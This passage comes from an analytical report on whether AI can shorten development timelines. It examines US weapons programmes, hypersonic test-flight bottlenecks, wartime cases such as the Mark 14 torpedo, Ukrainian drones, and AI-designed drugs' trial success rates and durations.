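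| F-22 sensors | A part failed and delayed the hardware for the first flight test | Small |
| Nuclear-armed cruise missile | The old aircraft that support its test flights were too often unfit to fly | Almost none |

Doing design, software and engineering analysis instantly would shorten a 149-month programme to about eight years if waiting for that work took up a third of the schedule, and to about six if it took up half. Judging by GAO's cases, a third seems plausible and half seems optimistic, but this is a guess, because the cases cover the causes of delays rather than whole schedules.

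Even a project with little new technology can be slow. The Air Force is replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers with commercial ones, and now expects this to take 14 years from the start of the programme to the first usable aircraft.

Some of the delay comes from how the Pentagon sets requirements and pays for weapons. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), programmes have to secure long-term funding before anyone fully understands what they need. Officials also have a reason to award large contracts quickly, because the money may otherwise go to another programme. The leading companies that GAO studied reconsider the case for each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have validated a basic version.

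An AI could produce a more realistic schedule, but officials might not welcome it. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, one reason forecasts for new weapons are too hopeful is deliberate misrepresentation by managers seeking resources. For example, a manager who asks for 12 years may lose the money to one who promises six.

### Starting before the technology is ready

The Pentagon has a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for weapons that it expects to prototype or field within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, according to GAO.

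GAO judges maturity on a nine-level scale of technology readiness. At levels 3 and 4, where some of the 18 programmes started, the technology has worked only in a laboratory. At level 7, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and GAO counts the technology as mature. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing in space is so difficult. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports GAO's finding that moving up even one level can take several years and that the later steps are harder.

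AI could help a programme choose better technologies, predict which ones are likely to fail, or find a design that doesn't need the unready ones. But calculation alone cannot take a technology to level 7, because that level requires a physical test by definition.

GAO's example of success is the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so this example makes the rule look slightly stronger than it is. By contrast, the Navy spent 15 years and about \$500 million on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 because its barrels wore out quickly and it needed more power than ships could easily supply.

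GAO recommends that rapid programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. This would probably reduce waste, since fewer people would be waiting for one unready part. It would also make weapons development look faster than it is. If engineers spend five years maturing a sensor before starting a five-year programme, the official duration is five years, but the weapon arrives ten years after work on the sensor began.

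### Hypersonic missiles and the shortage of test flights

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Its surface can exceed 1,100 °C, and the air around it begins to ionise. Some wind tunnels reach the right speeds, but only for about 20 milliseconds at a time, a heat-shield maker told Aerospace America. Engineers therefore need real flights, each of which requires a rocket, a test vehicle, a long stretch of empty land or sea, and equipment to track the vehicle.

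For about 20 years the US made roughly one such flight a year. Iain Boyd, an aerospace professor at the University of Colorado, told Aerospace America that China is believed to have flown tens of times as many. Doug Crowe, whose organisation recruits companies for the Pentagon's test flights, said engineers who change a design may wait six months or more to fly it.

The cycle model shows how such waits lengthen a project. Suppose a missile component needs five cycles, each with two months of design, two of building and six of waiting for a flight test.

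| Change | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| Instant design | 40 | 1.25 |
| One-month wait for a flight | 25 | 2 |
| Both | 15 | 3.3 |

More frequent flights would help this project much more than instant design, and would also make instant design more valuable.

Ground-test facilities are also scarce. rebuilding.tech's *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy proposal, quotes people in the industry who say that companies have booked nearly every suitable wind tunnel for a year or more ahead. Preparing instruments and safety analyses for a flight can also take months. AI could shorten the safety analyses, but it would not make more wind tunnels available.

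High-speed flight tests can be frequent. The US flew its X-15 rocket planes 199 times between 1959 and 1968, or about 20 times a year, though not always at hypersonic speed. It had three aircraft, which it could land and reuse.

The Pentagon is now trying to return to roughly that rate. In January 2025 it gave Kratos a five-year contract worth \$1.45 billion to organise test flights, and in July Congress added \$400 million. Stratolaunch and Varda later received an award for reusable vehicles, according to AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*. The Pentagon aims for up to 50 flights a year, which Crowe expected to reach by 2027.

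The cost of a test flight has apparently fallen a great deal. The Pentagon used to pay about \$100 million for one, while Varda and Rocket Lab now quote around \$10 million or less and Stratolaunch about \$3 million. These figures come from companies that sell flights, and the cheaper vehicles carry components and materials rather than a complete missile.

Stratolaunch's record so far suggests progress, but slower than planned. Two flights of its reusable Talon-A met the Pentagon's performance targets to within 1%, its chief executive told Albon (2025), in *Stratolaunch hits milestone with fully reusable hypersonic testbed*. In mid-2025 the company had flown four times and hoped to reach one hypersonic flight a month by the end of the year. *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone* (Wall, 2026) reports that it had passed ten flights in total by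 August 2026, which is about one every two months since mid-2025.

Even fifty flights a year would not give every team a weekly test. The head of one startup estimated that customers wanted to fly about 500 hypersonic payloads in 2025. Some flights can carry several payloads, but at one per flight, flying all 500 would take ten years. If AI made it easy to invent new heat shields and control surfaces, the wait would presumably get longer.

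Building test vehicles also takes time. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has flown a small hypersonic demonstrator with an entirely 3D-printed airframe, and expects the method to make test vehicles more readily available.

### Missiles with little room for failure

The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile shows how scarce test flights affect a schedule. GAO found that the programme had cut its planned flights from seven to five and had "effectively zero margin" left. To save time, engineers were validating some parts while still designing the missile, so a failed part could force them to redo the design. If one flight failed seriously, the programme would probably not finish all five within its five-year limit.

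Five flights are also very few for establishing reliability. Even five successes would show with 95% confidence only that the missile works at least 55% of the time. The Air Force plans to order more missiles before the flights are complete.

Some of the flights will be in Australia, partly because access to test ranges is limited, according to TWZ. In 2026 The Nightly's *Woomera Range Complex* reported that a US team had arrived at a range in South Australia for secret trials linked to the two countries' research on such missiles.

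The Army's ground-launched hypersonic missile reached its first unit more than two years late. Flight tests had exposed problems, and the Army and Navy stopped production until a test succeeded in late 2024. Production then became the bottleneck. GAO blamed the delay to the second unit's missiles partly on "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards", the kind of problem AI could help fix without designing anything. The two services launched the missile successfully again in March 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and Navy Continue Tests of Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

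Slower missiles have similar trouble. The new nuclear-armed cruise missile made nine test flights in about the first 15 months of developmental testing. It must make 27 more before operational testing starts in September 2027, so the programme has to fly more than twice as often as before, with the same unreliable old aircraft.

### What urgency bought in the Second World War

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had nearly everything a government can give a project, and at its peak it employed about 130,000 people. The US Army took it over in the summer of 1942, tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and dropped two on Japan that August.

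The Manhattan Project's leaders saved time by paying for several approaches at once. They did not know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they built large plants for more than one way of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. Under Loch and colleagues' model of testing, trying several approaches at once is the better choice when a round of delay would be very harmful, as it seemed to be when Germany might get the bomb first.

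The project also built factories before it had finished designing a weapon. More than four-fifths of its spending went on the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The first bomb was ready in May 1945 except for its uranium, and there was not enough uranium until late July, so even instant design would not have brought that bomb forward.

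Plutonium was different because the scientists could not plan everything from what they already knew. In 1944, measurements on the first reactor-produced plutonium showed that the plutonium weapon they had planned would not work. They reorganised the laboratory around another approach and had a bomb to test a year later. Much better designers might have shortened that year, but nobody could have made the measurements until a reactor had produced the plutonium.

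The two bombs also received very different amounts of testing. The scientists were confident enough in the simpler uranium weapon to use it without a full test, and they had too little uranium to spare for one. They were much less sure of the plutonium weapon and tested it 24 days before its use. Before that test, some of the world's best physicists bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was about 20,000 tons.

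Weapon makers once successfully relied on their reasoning instead of a test, for the design they understood best. That is consistent with the record of simulation, but one success does not show how often such confidence would be right.

### Two weapons with opposite test records

The proximity fuze was almost as urgent and much easier to test. It was a tiny radio in an anti-aircraft shell that set off the explosive near the target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit. American work on it began in August 1940, and a US cruiser first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943, 29 months later.

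The hard part of developing the proximity fuze was making glass radio valves that could survive being shot from a gun. The engineers fired shells almost straight up, dug them out of the ground, looked at what had broken and tried again. A test took minutes and used an ordinary gun. In January 1942 about half of a batch worked, which the Navy decided was good enough to start production. A peacetime buyer would probably have wanted a higher success rate, but even an unreliable proximity fuze was far better than the existing fuzes. In a trial that August, the shells destroyed all the available target drones on the first day.

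By contrast, the US Navy hardly ever fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead at a target before the war, because each one cost about \$10,000 and the Navy had few to spare. The Mark 14 was the main weapon of American submarines when the country entered the war in December 1941.

The torpedo had three serious faults, and each one made the next harder to see:

- It ran about 11 feet too deep. In June 1942 officers in Western Australia fired several through a fishing net and measured the holes.
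- Its magnetic exploder, which was meant to go off underneath a ship, often went off early or not at all. The Pacific Fleet switched it off in mid-1943.
- Its contact exploder often failed in a direct, square hit. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stationary tanker again and again, and 11 of its torpedoes failed to explode.

Tests in Hawaii, including shots at an underwater cliff, soon revealed the last fault. Workshops made a better part, and submarines had it by autumn. The fixes took weeks, but finding all three faults took almost two years, partly because the Navy's ordnance bureau blamed the crews for misses instead of testing the torpedo.

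An AI that reviewed the design might have found some of these faults, and could have pointed out that practice torpedoes differed in weight from armed ones. But the bureau did not believe the reports it already had from submarine captains, and it would have found a few dozen live shots in the 1930s harder to dismiss.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Small drones are the weapons least limited by physical testing. According to Steckler, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022, and can now do so in as little as two weeks. Much of the testing happens in combat. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," when asked about the risk of sending faulty drones to the front.

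Ukraine and Russia keep changing their drones because each side finds new ways to stop the other's. When jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, some units began to steer drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Others added software that keeps a drone flying toward a chosen target after it loses contact. People in the industry commonly say that a drone that can cope with a new kind of jamming appears weeks or a few months after the jamming does.

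Several things make this speed possible. The drones are cheap, and most of their motors, cameras and batteries are existing commercial products. They carry no crew, and they fly slowly in ordinary air, so their designers meet few surprises in the physics. Users can also tolerate a high failure rate, because the drones that hit can destroy far more valuable targets.

The number of drones matters too. Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day, so its forces launch 299, the number of trials needed to prove 99% reliability, in less than an hour. That many trials would be impractical for a large missile. However, the drones are of many kinds, and a launch is informative only if somebody records what happened and tells the manufacturer.

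AI is already used in the drones themselves. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A guidance module from one Ukrainian company costs about \$300. Since the improvement is mostly software, manufacturers can send it to drones without changing the factory. Faster AI programmers could presumably shorten the update cycle further.

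Weapons that are tested too little can still fail in combat. US Switchblade drones performed poorly in Ukraine because they had not been tested against jamming as heavy as they met there. A testing approach that works for a cheap drone with a human pilot may also not work for one that chooses its own targets, since a mistake could kill friendly soldiers or civilians. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that its forces do not yet trust drones to operate without pilots.

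The US has had one comparable success, a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. The small company SpektreWorks won a \$30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and US forces used it in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied much of it from Iran's Shahed, which had flown in large numbers in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the design had already been partly tested in other countries' wars.

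More complicated systems have taken much longer, even after a quick start. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 in response to an urgent request. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The THAAD missile-defence system took 16 years from contract to first fielding, including several years of failed tests that its maker attributed to rushed development and poor quality control.

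Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to reduce most barriers to military AI, but not all. Factories and supply chains take time to build, and the US still depends on China for many drone parts. One manufacturer said building drones in the US costs 100 times as much because of restrictions on Chinese components.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The US has relied on simulation for its nuclear weapons since September 1992, when it carried out the last of more than 1,000 explosive tests. This is probably the most ambitious attempt to replace physical testing. In October 2025 President Trump announced that testing would resume, but the energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

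The work, called stockpile stewardship, still involves a lot of physical testing. Technicians take some warheads apart every year to look for signs of ageing. The military flies missiles with dummy warheads, and laboratories study how old materials behave. Scientists use supercomputers to calculate whether any change they find would matter, and they check the programs against new laboratory experiments and records of past explosive tests. Each year the heads of the nuclear laboratories report to the government on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires an explosive test, which the government has so far not carried out.

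The simulations can do this because assessing a known weapon is easier than predicting how an unknown one will behave. Engineers know that the original design worked, so they only have to determine whether a small change, such as an aged component or a replacement part, would make it fail. The programs also contain approximations that scientists adjusted to match the old tests. These are reliable for weapons similar to those tested, but they may not hold for a design that creates different conditions. One of the same laboratories produced the laser-fusion simulations that failed to predict the results of the 2012 ignition campaign.

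The US government acted on this distinction in 2007, when it chose between two proposals for a new warhead and picked the one closer to a design that had been explosively tested. Congress stopped paying for the project soon afterwards, partly because of doubts that the laboratories could vouch for a new warhead without a test.

AI could get more information from the old records, and it might find errors in the programs that people have missed and recommend better laboratory experiments. But the records cover only the conditions that the old explosions created. A country that wanted a very different weapon would have to test it or accept less confidence in it, however good its designers were.

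An existing warhead design can still need new parts. The warhead for the new cruise missile is an existing design in a life-extension programme. According to GAO, the Department of Energy considers 80% of the warhead's critical technologies mature and may not finish the rest until late in fiscal year 2026.

### The 2025 reforms and the cuts to testing

In November 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered a broad overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He abolished its system for setting requirements. Under a new strategy, programmes are to replace the formal analysis of alternatives, fit their test plans to the size and type of the weapon, and build from modules that they can upgrade separately. The Pentagon is also considering a new route for combining commercial products into a working system within 24 months. Congress wrote some related changes into law in December 2025.

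The reforms mostly address institutional waits, and could save years in programmes where those waits are long. They do less for a programme that needs more flights or a better factory. GAO is cautious because the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms and has not acted on most of GAO's recommendations about developing weapons iteratively. Many programmes have also lost staff, which could slow them as they try to change how they work.

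The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity to judge test results. A memorandum in May 2025 cut the staff of its independent testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, according to Steckler. The office oversees operational testing across the armed forces. Two of its former directors have warned that the cuts could leave troops with new equipment that fails when they need it most.

Supporters of the cuts can reasonably argue that some oversight duplicated what the Army, Navy and Air Force already do. AI could also help a smaller staff to plan tests and interpret the results. But a missile needs the same number of test flights however many people review them. If fewer people check the evidence, a programme may officially finish sooner but leave soldiers to find the remaining faults, as submarine crews did with the Mark 14.

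### Reports of AI weapons design in China

Several news reports suggest that Chinese engineers are already using AI to design weapons much faster. In the best known, from March 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had done nearly a year's work on a warship in one day. The claim came from a paper by Luo Wei and colleagues at the China Ship Design and Research Centre, in the Chinese journal *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Systems*. They used AI to lay out a ship's electrical system and reported that it made no errors in more than 400 difficult tasks.

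This is an impressive gain, but on only one part of a warship's design. Suppose a ship takes ten years from first design to service, including one year of electrical design during which all other work waits. Reducing that year to a day would make the project about 1.1 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if other work normally continues during that year.

In a 2025 interview with Chinese media, Wang Yongqing, a leading fighter designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, said the institute was exploring the use of language models. He did not say how much sooner an aircraft would be ready as a result. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported the same year that a system based on DeepSeek's model could work through 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Their system plans simulated battles and does not design weapons, although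 news coverage often groups the two together.

China may well be developing some weapons faster than the US, but there is little published evidence that AI is the cause. Its lead seems clearest in hypersonic missiles, and Boyd's explanation for that lead, more testing, is simpler. China was flying many times as many tests as the US long before language models could help with engineering.

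## What AI has changed in drug development

Companies began testing AI-designed medicines in people around 2020, so several years of results can now be compared with those of ordinary drugs. So far AI has greatly sped up the search for promising molecules but has done little to shorten the trials that follow.

### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then improve the compound until it is potent and stable. Researchers test it in cells and animals, then in people in three phases of trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm those signs in hundreds or thousands more. A regulator, such as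 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each stage of drug development, based largely on data from big drug companies.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Cost per project | Cost per launched drug, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 1 | 80% | \$1 million | \$24 million |
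| Choosing the best family of compounds | 1.5 | 75% | \$2.5 million | \$49 million |
| Improving the compound | 2 | 85% | \$10 million | \$146 million |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% | \$5 million | \$62 million |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | \$15 million | \$128 million |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | \$40 million | \$185 million |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | \$150 million | \$235 million |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | \$40 million | \$44 million |
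| Total | 13.5 | | | \$873 million |

At these rates, a company has to start about 24 projects and put eight or nine drugs into Phase I to launch one. Other data are similar. Among 4,451 drugs in development between 2003 and 2011, success rates were 64% in Phase I, 32% in Phase II and 60% in Phase III, and about one in ten of the drugs that entered trials reached the market.

Trials now take longer than the table shows. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median clinical development time at 10 years in 2025, compared with the table's eight years from Phase I to launch. Adding the 5.5 years of work before Phase I brings the total to 15.5 years.

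Estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug vary widely. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts it at \$172.7 million, or \$515.8 million including spending on failed drugs. The total rises to \$879.3 million with the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. A well-known 2016 estimate by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues was about \$2.6 billion.

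AI has shortened the first three stages in some projects. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, took about 18 months to get from a target to an improved compound for a lung disease, compared with a typical four to five years. No similar gain has appeared in trials yet. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024, so the 10 years in 2025 was an increase.

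### Faster discovery or fewer failures

If every project matched Insilico's 18 months, the 15.5-year timeline would fall to 12.5 years, a speed-up of 1.24. Instant discovery would cut it to 11 years, a speed-up of 1.4. Under Amdahl's law, that is the maximum speed-up if the animal tests and trials take as long as they do now.

Raising the success rate spreads the cost of failures over more successful drugs, but it doesn't shorten the development of any one of them. The table applies hypothetical improvements, one at a time, to Paul and colleagues' figures.

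| Change | Cost per launched drug | Drugs entering Phase I per launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$873 million | 8.6 |
| First three stages instant and free | \$654 million | 8.6 |
| Phase I success rises from 54% to 87% | \$718 million | 5.3 |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 68% | \$576 million | 4.3 |

Doubling the success rate in Phase II saves more money than making discovery free. It also doubles the number of new drugs a company gets from the same number of Phase I trials, which matters if patients and hospitals willing to take part are scarce.

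Fewer failures can also bring a treatment sooner when a disease needs several attempts. Suppose researchers have to take candidates through Phases I and II one at a time, because they learn from each failure what to try next. At the original success rates, they need about 16 years on average to get a drug through Phase II, compared with about eight at 68%. Most companies pursue several candidates at once, so they would usually save less time than this.

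Including the cost of capital narrows the gap between the savings from free discovery and those from doubling Phase II success, because companies spend the discovery money first and wait longest to get it back. Paul and colleagues use a cost of capital of 11% a year. At that rate, free discovery would save 38% of the cost of a drug, and doubling Phase II success would save 40%.

### Why drugs became harder to find

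The tools of drug discovery improved greatly long before modern AI. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s onwards, and that testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s.

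Inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Scannell called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. Drugs in trials also became more likely to fail than in the 1970s. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of development costs to failures.

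Some of the rise has little to do with science. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in 1950, and a new drug has to improve on the good, cheap drugs that doctors can already prescribe. A common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley are wary of this explanation because people tend to judge how easy a drug was to find by what it cost, which makes the reasoning circular.

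Scannell and Bosley's explanation concerns the tests researchers use to choose drugs before trials. A cell culture or a sick mouse is useful only if the drugs that do well in it also tend to do well in patients. They call this predictive validity.

### Predictive validity against numbers of compounds

In their model, every candidate has a score $Y$ in the laboratory test and a score $R$ in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, $\rho$ (rho), measures predictive validity. It is 0 if the test is no better than chance and 1 if it ranks the candidates perfectly. The company picks candidates that score above a threshold $y_t$ in the laboratory, and a drug works if it scores above $r_t$ in patients. The share of picks that work is

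$$P(R \ge r_t \mid Y \ge y_t)$$

Screening more compounds lets the company set a higher $y_t$ and pick only the very best. If 1% of all candidates would work in patients, the model gives these results:

| Correlation with results in patients | Compounds screened for each one picked | Share of picks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 14% |
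| 0.5 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 35% |

Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 is almost as good as screening 100 times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they examined, an increase of 0.1 helps more than a tenfold increase in screening. Most people in the field would hardly notice a change of 0.1, whereas a tenfold increase in screening is easy to measure and report to a manager. Screening more compounds helps a lot when the test is already good and working drugs are very rare.

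Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of these tests has fallen because the best ones led to effective drugs and were then needed less. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in a dish and in a mouse will often kill them in a person, so researchers found many good antibiotics and had less need to look for more. Alzheimer's disease had no comparably good test, so researchers kept using poor ones. This would explain how drug discovery could get worse while nearly every tool improved.

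It is still a hypothesis, because measuring a test's validity precisely would mean trying many drugs in both the test and people, including drugs that looked bad in the test, which nobody would allow. There is plenty of indirect evidence that animal tests are often poor guides. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people. New drug approvals rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley link to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

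If Scannell and Bosley are right, an AI that only designs more molecules, or better ones for a given target, improves the less important factor. The automated laboratories described earlier have the same limit if they run poor tests faster. AI could do much more by choosing better targets. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supported a link between the target and the disease, and AI is good at searching genetic data. AI could also check old laboratory tests against the known results of past drugs. Scannell and Bosley recommend such a study, which would need no new patients.

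### What counts as AI-designed

AI can contribute to a drug by picking the target, designing the molecule, or suggesting a new disease for an old drug. Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" in any of these cases, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that some use the label when AI helped with only one step. People still do much of the chemistry. *Computer-aided drug discovery* notes that every AI-supported drug it lists also relied on extensive medicinal chemistry and experiments.

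So whether regulators have ever approved an AI drug depends on what counts as one. As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But in February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help people with COVID-19. Trials showed that it did, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. The project was quick because earlier trials had already shown how safe the drug was.

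The table shows some of the best-known cases.

| Drug and developer | Disease | AI or computing used for | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Molecule | Awaiting the FDA's decision |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | In Phase III |
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Antibody | In Phase III |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for a known compound | Dropped after showing little benefit |
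| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Target | Failed in Phase II |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Target | Stopped after Phase I |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Stopped after Phase I |

### Success rates by phase

The most cited count of trial successes comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate of about 87% is well above the industry's usual 40–65%, while the Phase II rate of 40% is typical. With only 10 drugs, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it could be much better or much worse than usual.

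A newer analysis supports the same conclusion. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-supported drugs at small companies with other drugs at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-supported drugs succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group, but the two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II. Too few AI-supported drugs had finished Phase III to judge. Roland describes the sample as relatively small. Success rates across the whole industry did not change.

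*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a reason for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether the body absorbs and tolerates the molecule. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet at identifying which targets matter. Most of the programmes in Roland's analysis used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so their ordinary Phase II results are weak evidence about AI's ability to choose targets.

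Even the Phase I advantage may not be entirely due to AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A small company with only one or two drugs also has a strong reason to move on to Phase II after a mediocre Phase I result. Roland's comparison with similar companies should partly correct for this incentive, but not for the focus on well-understood biology and chemistry.

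If the Phase I advantage is real, it lowers the cost per launched drug by 18%, according to the cost table above. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group also judged the overall benefit positive but modest.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the purest example of an AI drug so far, because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase II trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China and reports that patients tolerated the drug well. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*.

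This is promising, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But only 18 patients received that dose and 17 received placebo, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years. Insilico has begun a Phase III trial that is due to include 320 patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had been treated, and called the trial the first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate:Biomedicines had started a Phase III trial of its AI-engineered antibody nine months earlier, so whether Insilico's was the first depends on how "driven by generative AI" is defined.

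Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021, after 18 months of discovery work. Reaching the first Phase III patient took another five and a half years.

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval but a weaker example of AI design. The company Nimbus developed it with software from Schrödinger that relies heavily on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. The drug targets TYK2, a protein that passes on immune signals. TYK2 was already well known, and the FDA had approved another drug that targets it in 2022. So the developers took little risk in choosing the target and used computing to make a better molecule.

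In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients by week 16, while the older drug, deucravacitinib, cleared 13.9% (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, thinks zasocitinib does better because it is more selective and blocks the immune signal for longer. pharmaphorum expects the FDA to decide in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

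The failures had various causes. Development of DSP-1181 stopped after Phase I despite a good safety record, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, which notes that companies also drop drugs for business reasons. Exscientia gave up another drug after a competitor's results suggested that the approach would not work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. PharmaVoice counts Verge's ALS drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. Several of these companies had relied on AI to understand a disease, which is harder than designing a molecule for a target already proved useful by another drug.

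### Why trials take years

A trial needs enough patients to separate the drug's effect from ordinary variation between people. With two equal groups, a common rule for the number in each is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ (sigma) is the standard deviation of patients' results and $\Delta$ (delta) is the difference that the drug makes. Suppose lung capacity over a year varies between patients with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres, and the drug saves 100. Each group then needs 144 patients. If the drug saves only 50 millilitres, each group needs 576, but if it saves 200, 36 are enough. Better drugs can therefore have much smaller trials, which is a way for AI design to save time in the clinic as well as in the laboratory.

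Enrolling patients in clinical trials is slow because hospitals have to find people who have the right disease, have no disqualifying conditions and agree to take part. According to Applied Clinical Trials, enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024.

A trial also has to last long enough for the disease to change measurably. Psoriasis is convenient to study because an estimated 64 million people have it (Everson, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*) and doctors can see within months whether the skin has cleared. Lung fibrosis changes much more slowly. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Phase III trial of another fibrosis drug, admilparant, that enrolled about 1,255 people and measured their lung capacity over 52 weeks. The lower dose significantly improved lung capacity compared with placebo, but the effect of twice that dose was not statistically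 significant. Few people would have predicted this result, which took a year of measurements to obtain.

By the same formula that applies to missiles, a trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one in 1,000 people. Zasocitinib's application is based on trials in nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). A one-year trial will miss a harm that takes five years to appear, however many people take part.

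Some of the time needed to develop a drug is spent waiting between trials. IQVIA (2025) found that these gaps typically added 17 months in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. Applied Clinical Trials attributes such gaps to late decisions and to people and resources that are not ready. AI could plausibly remove much of this wait, though somebody still has to agree to pay for the next trial.

### Ways to shorten a trial

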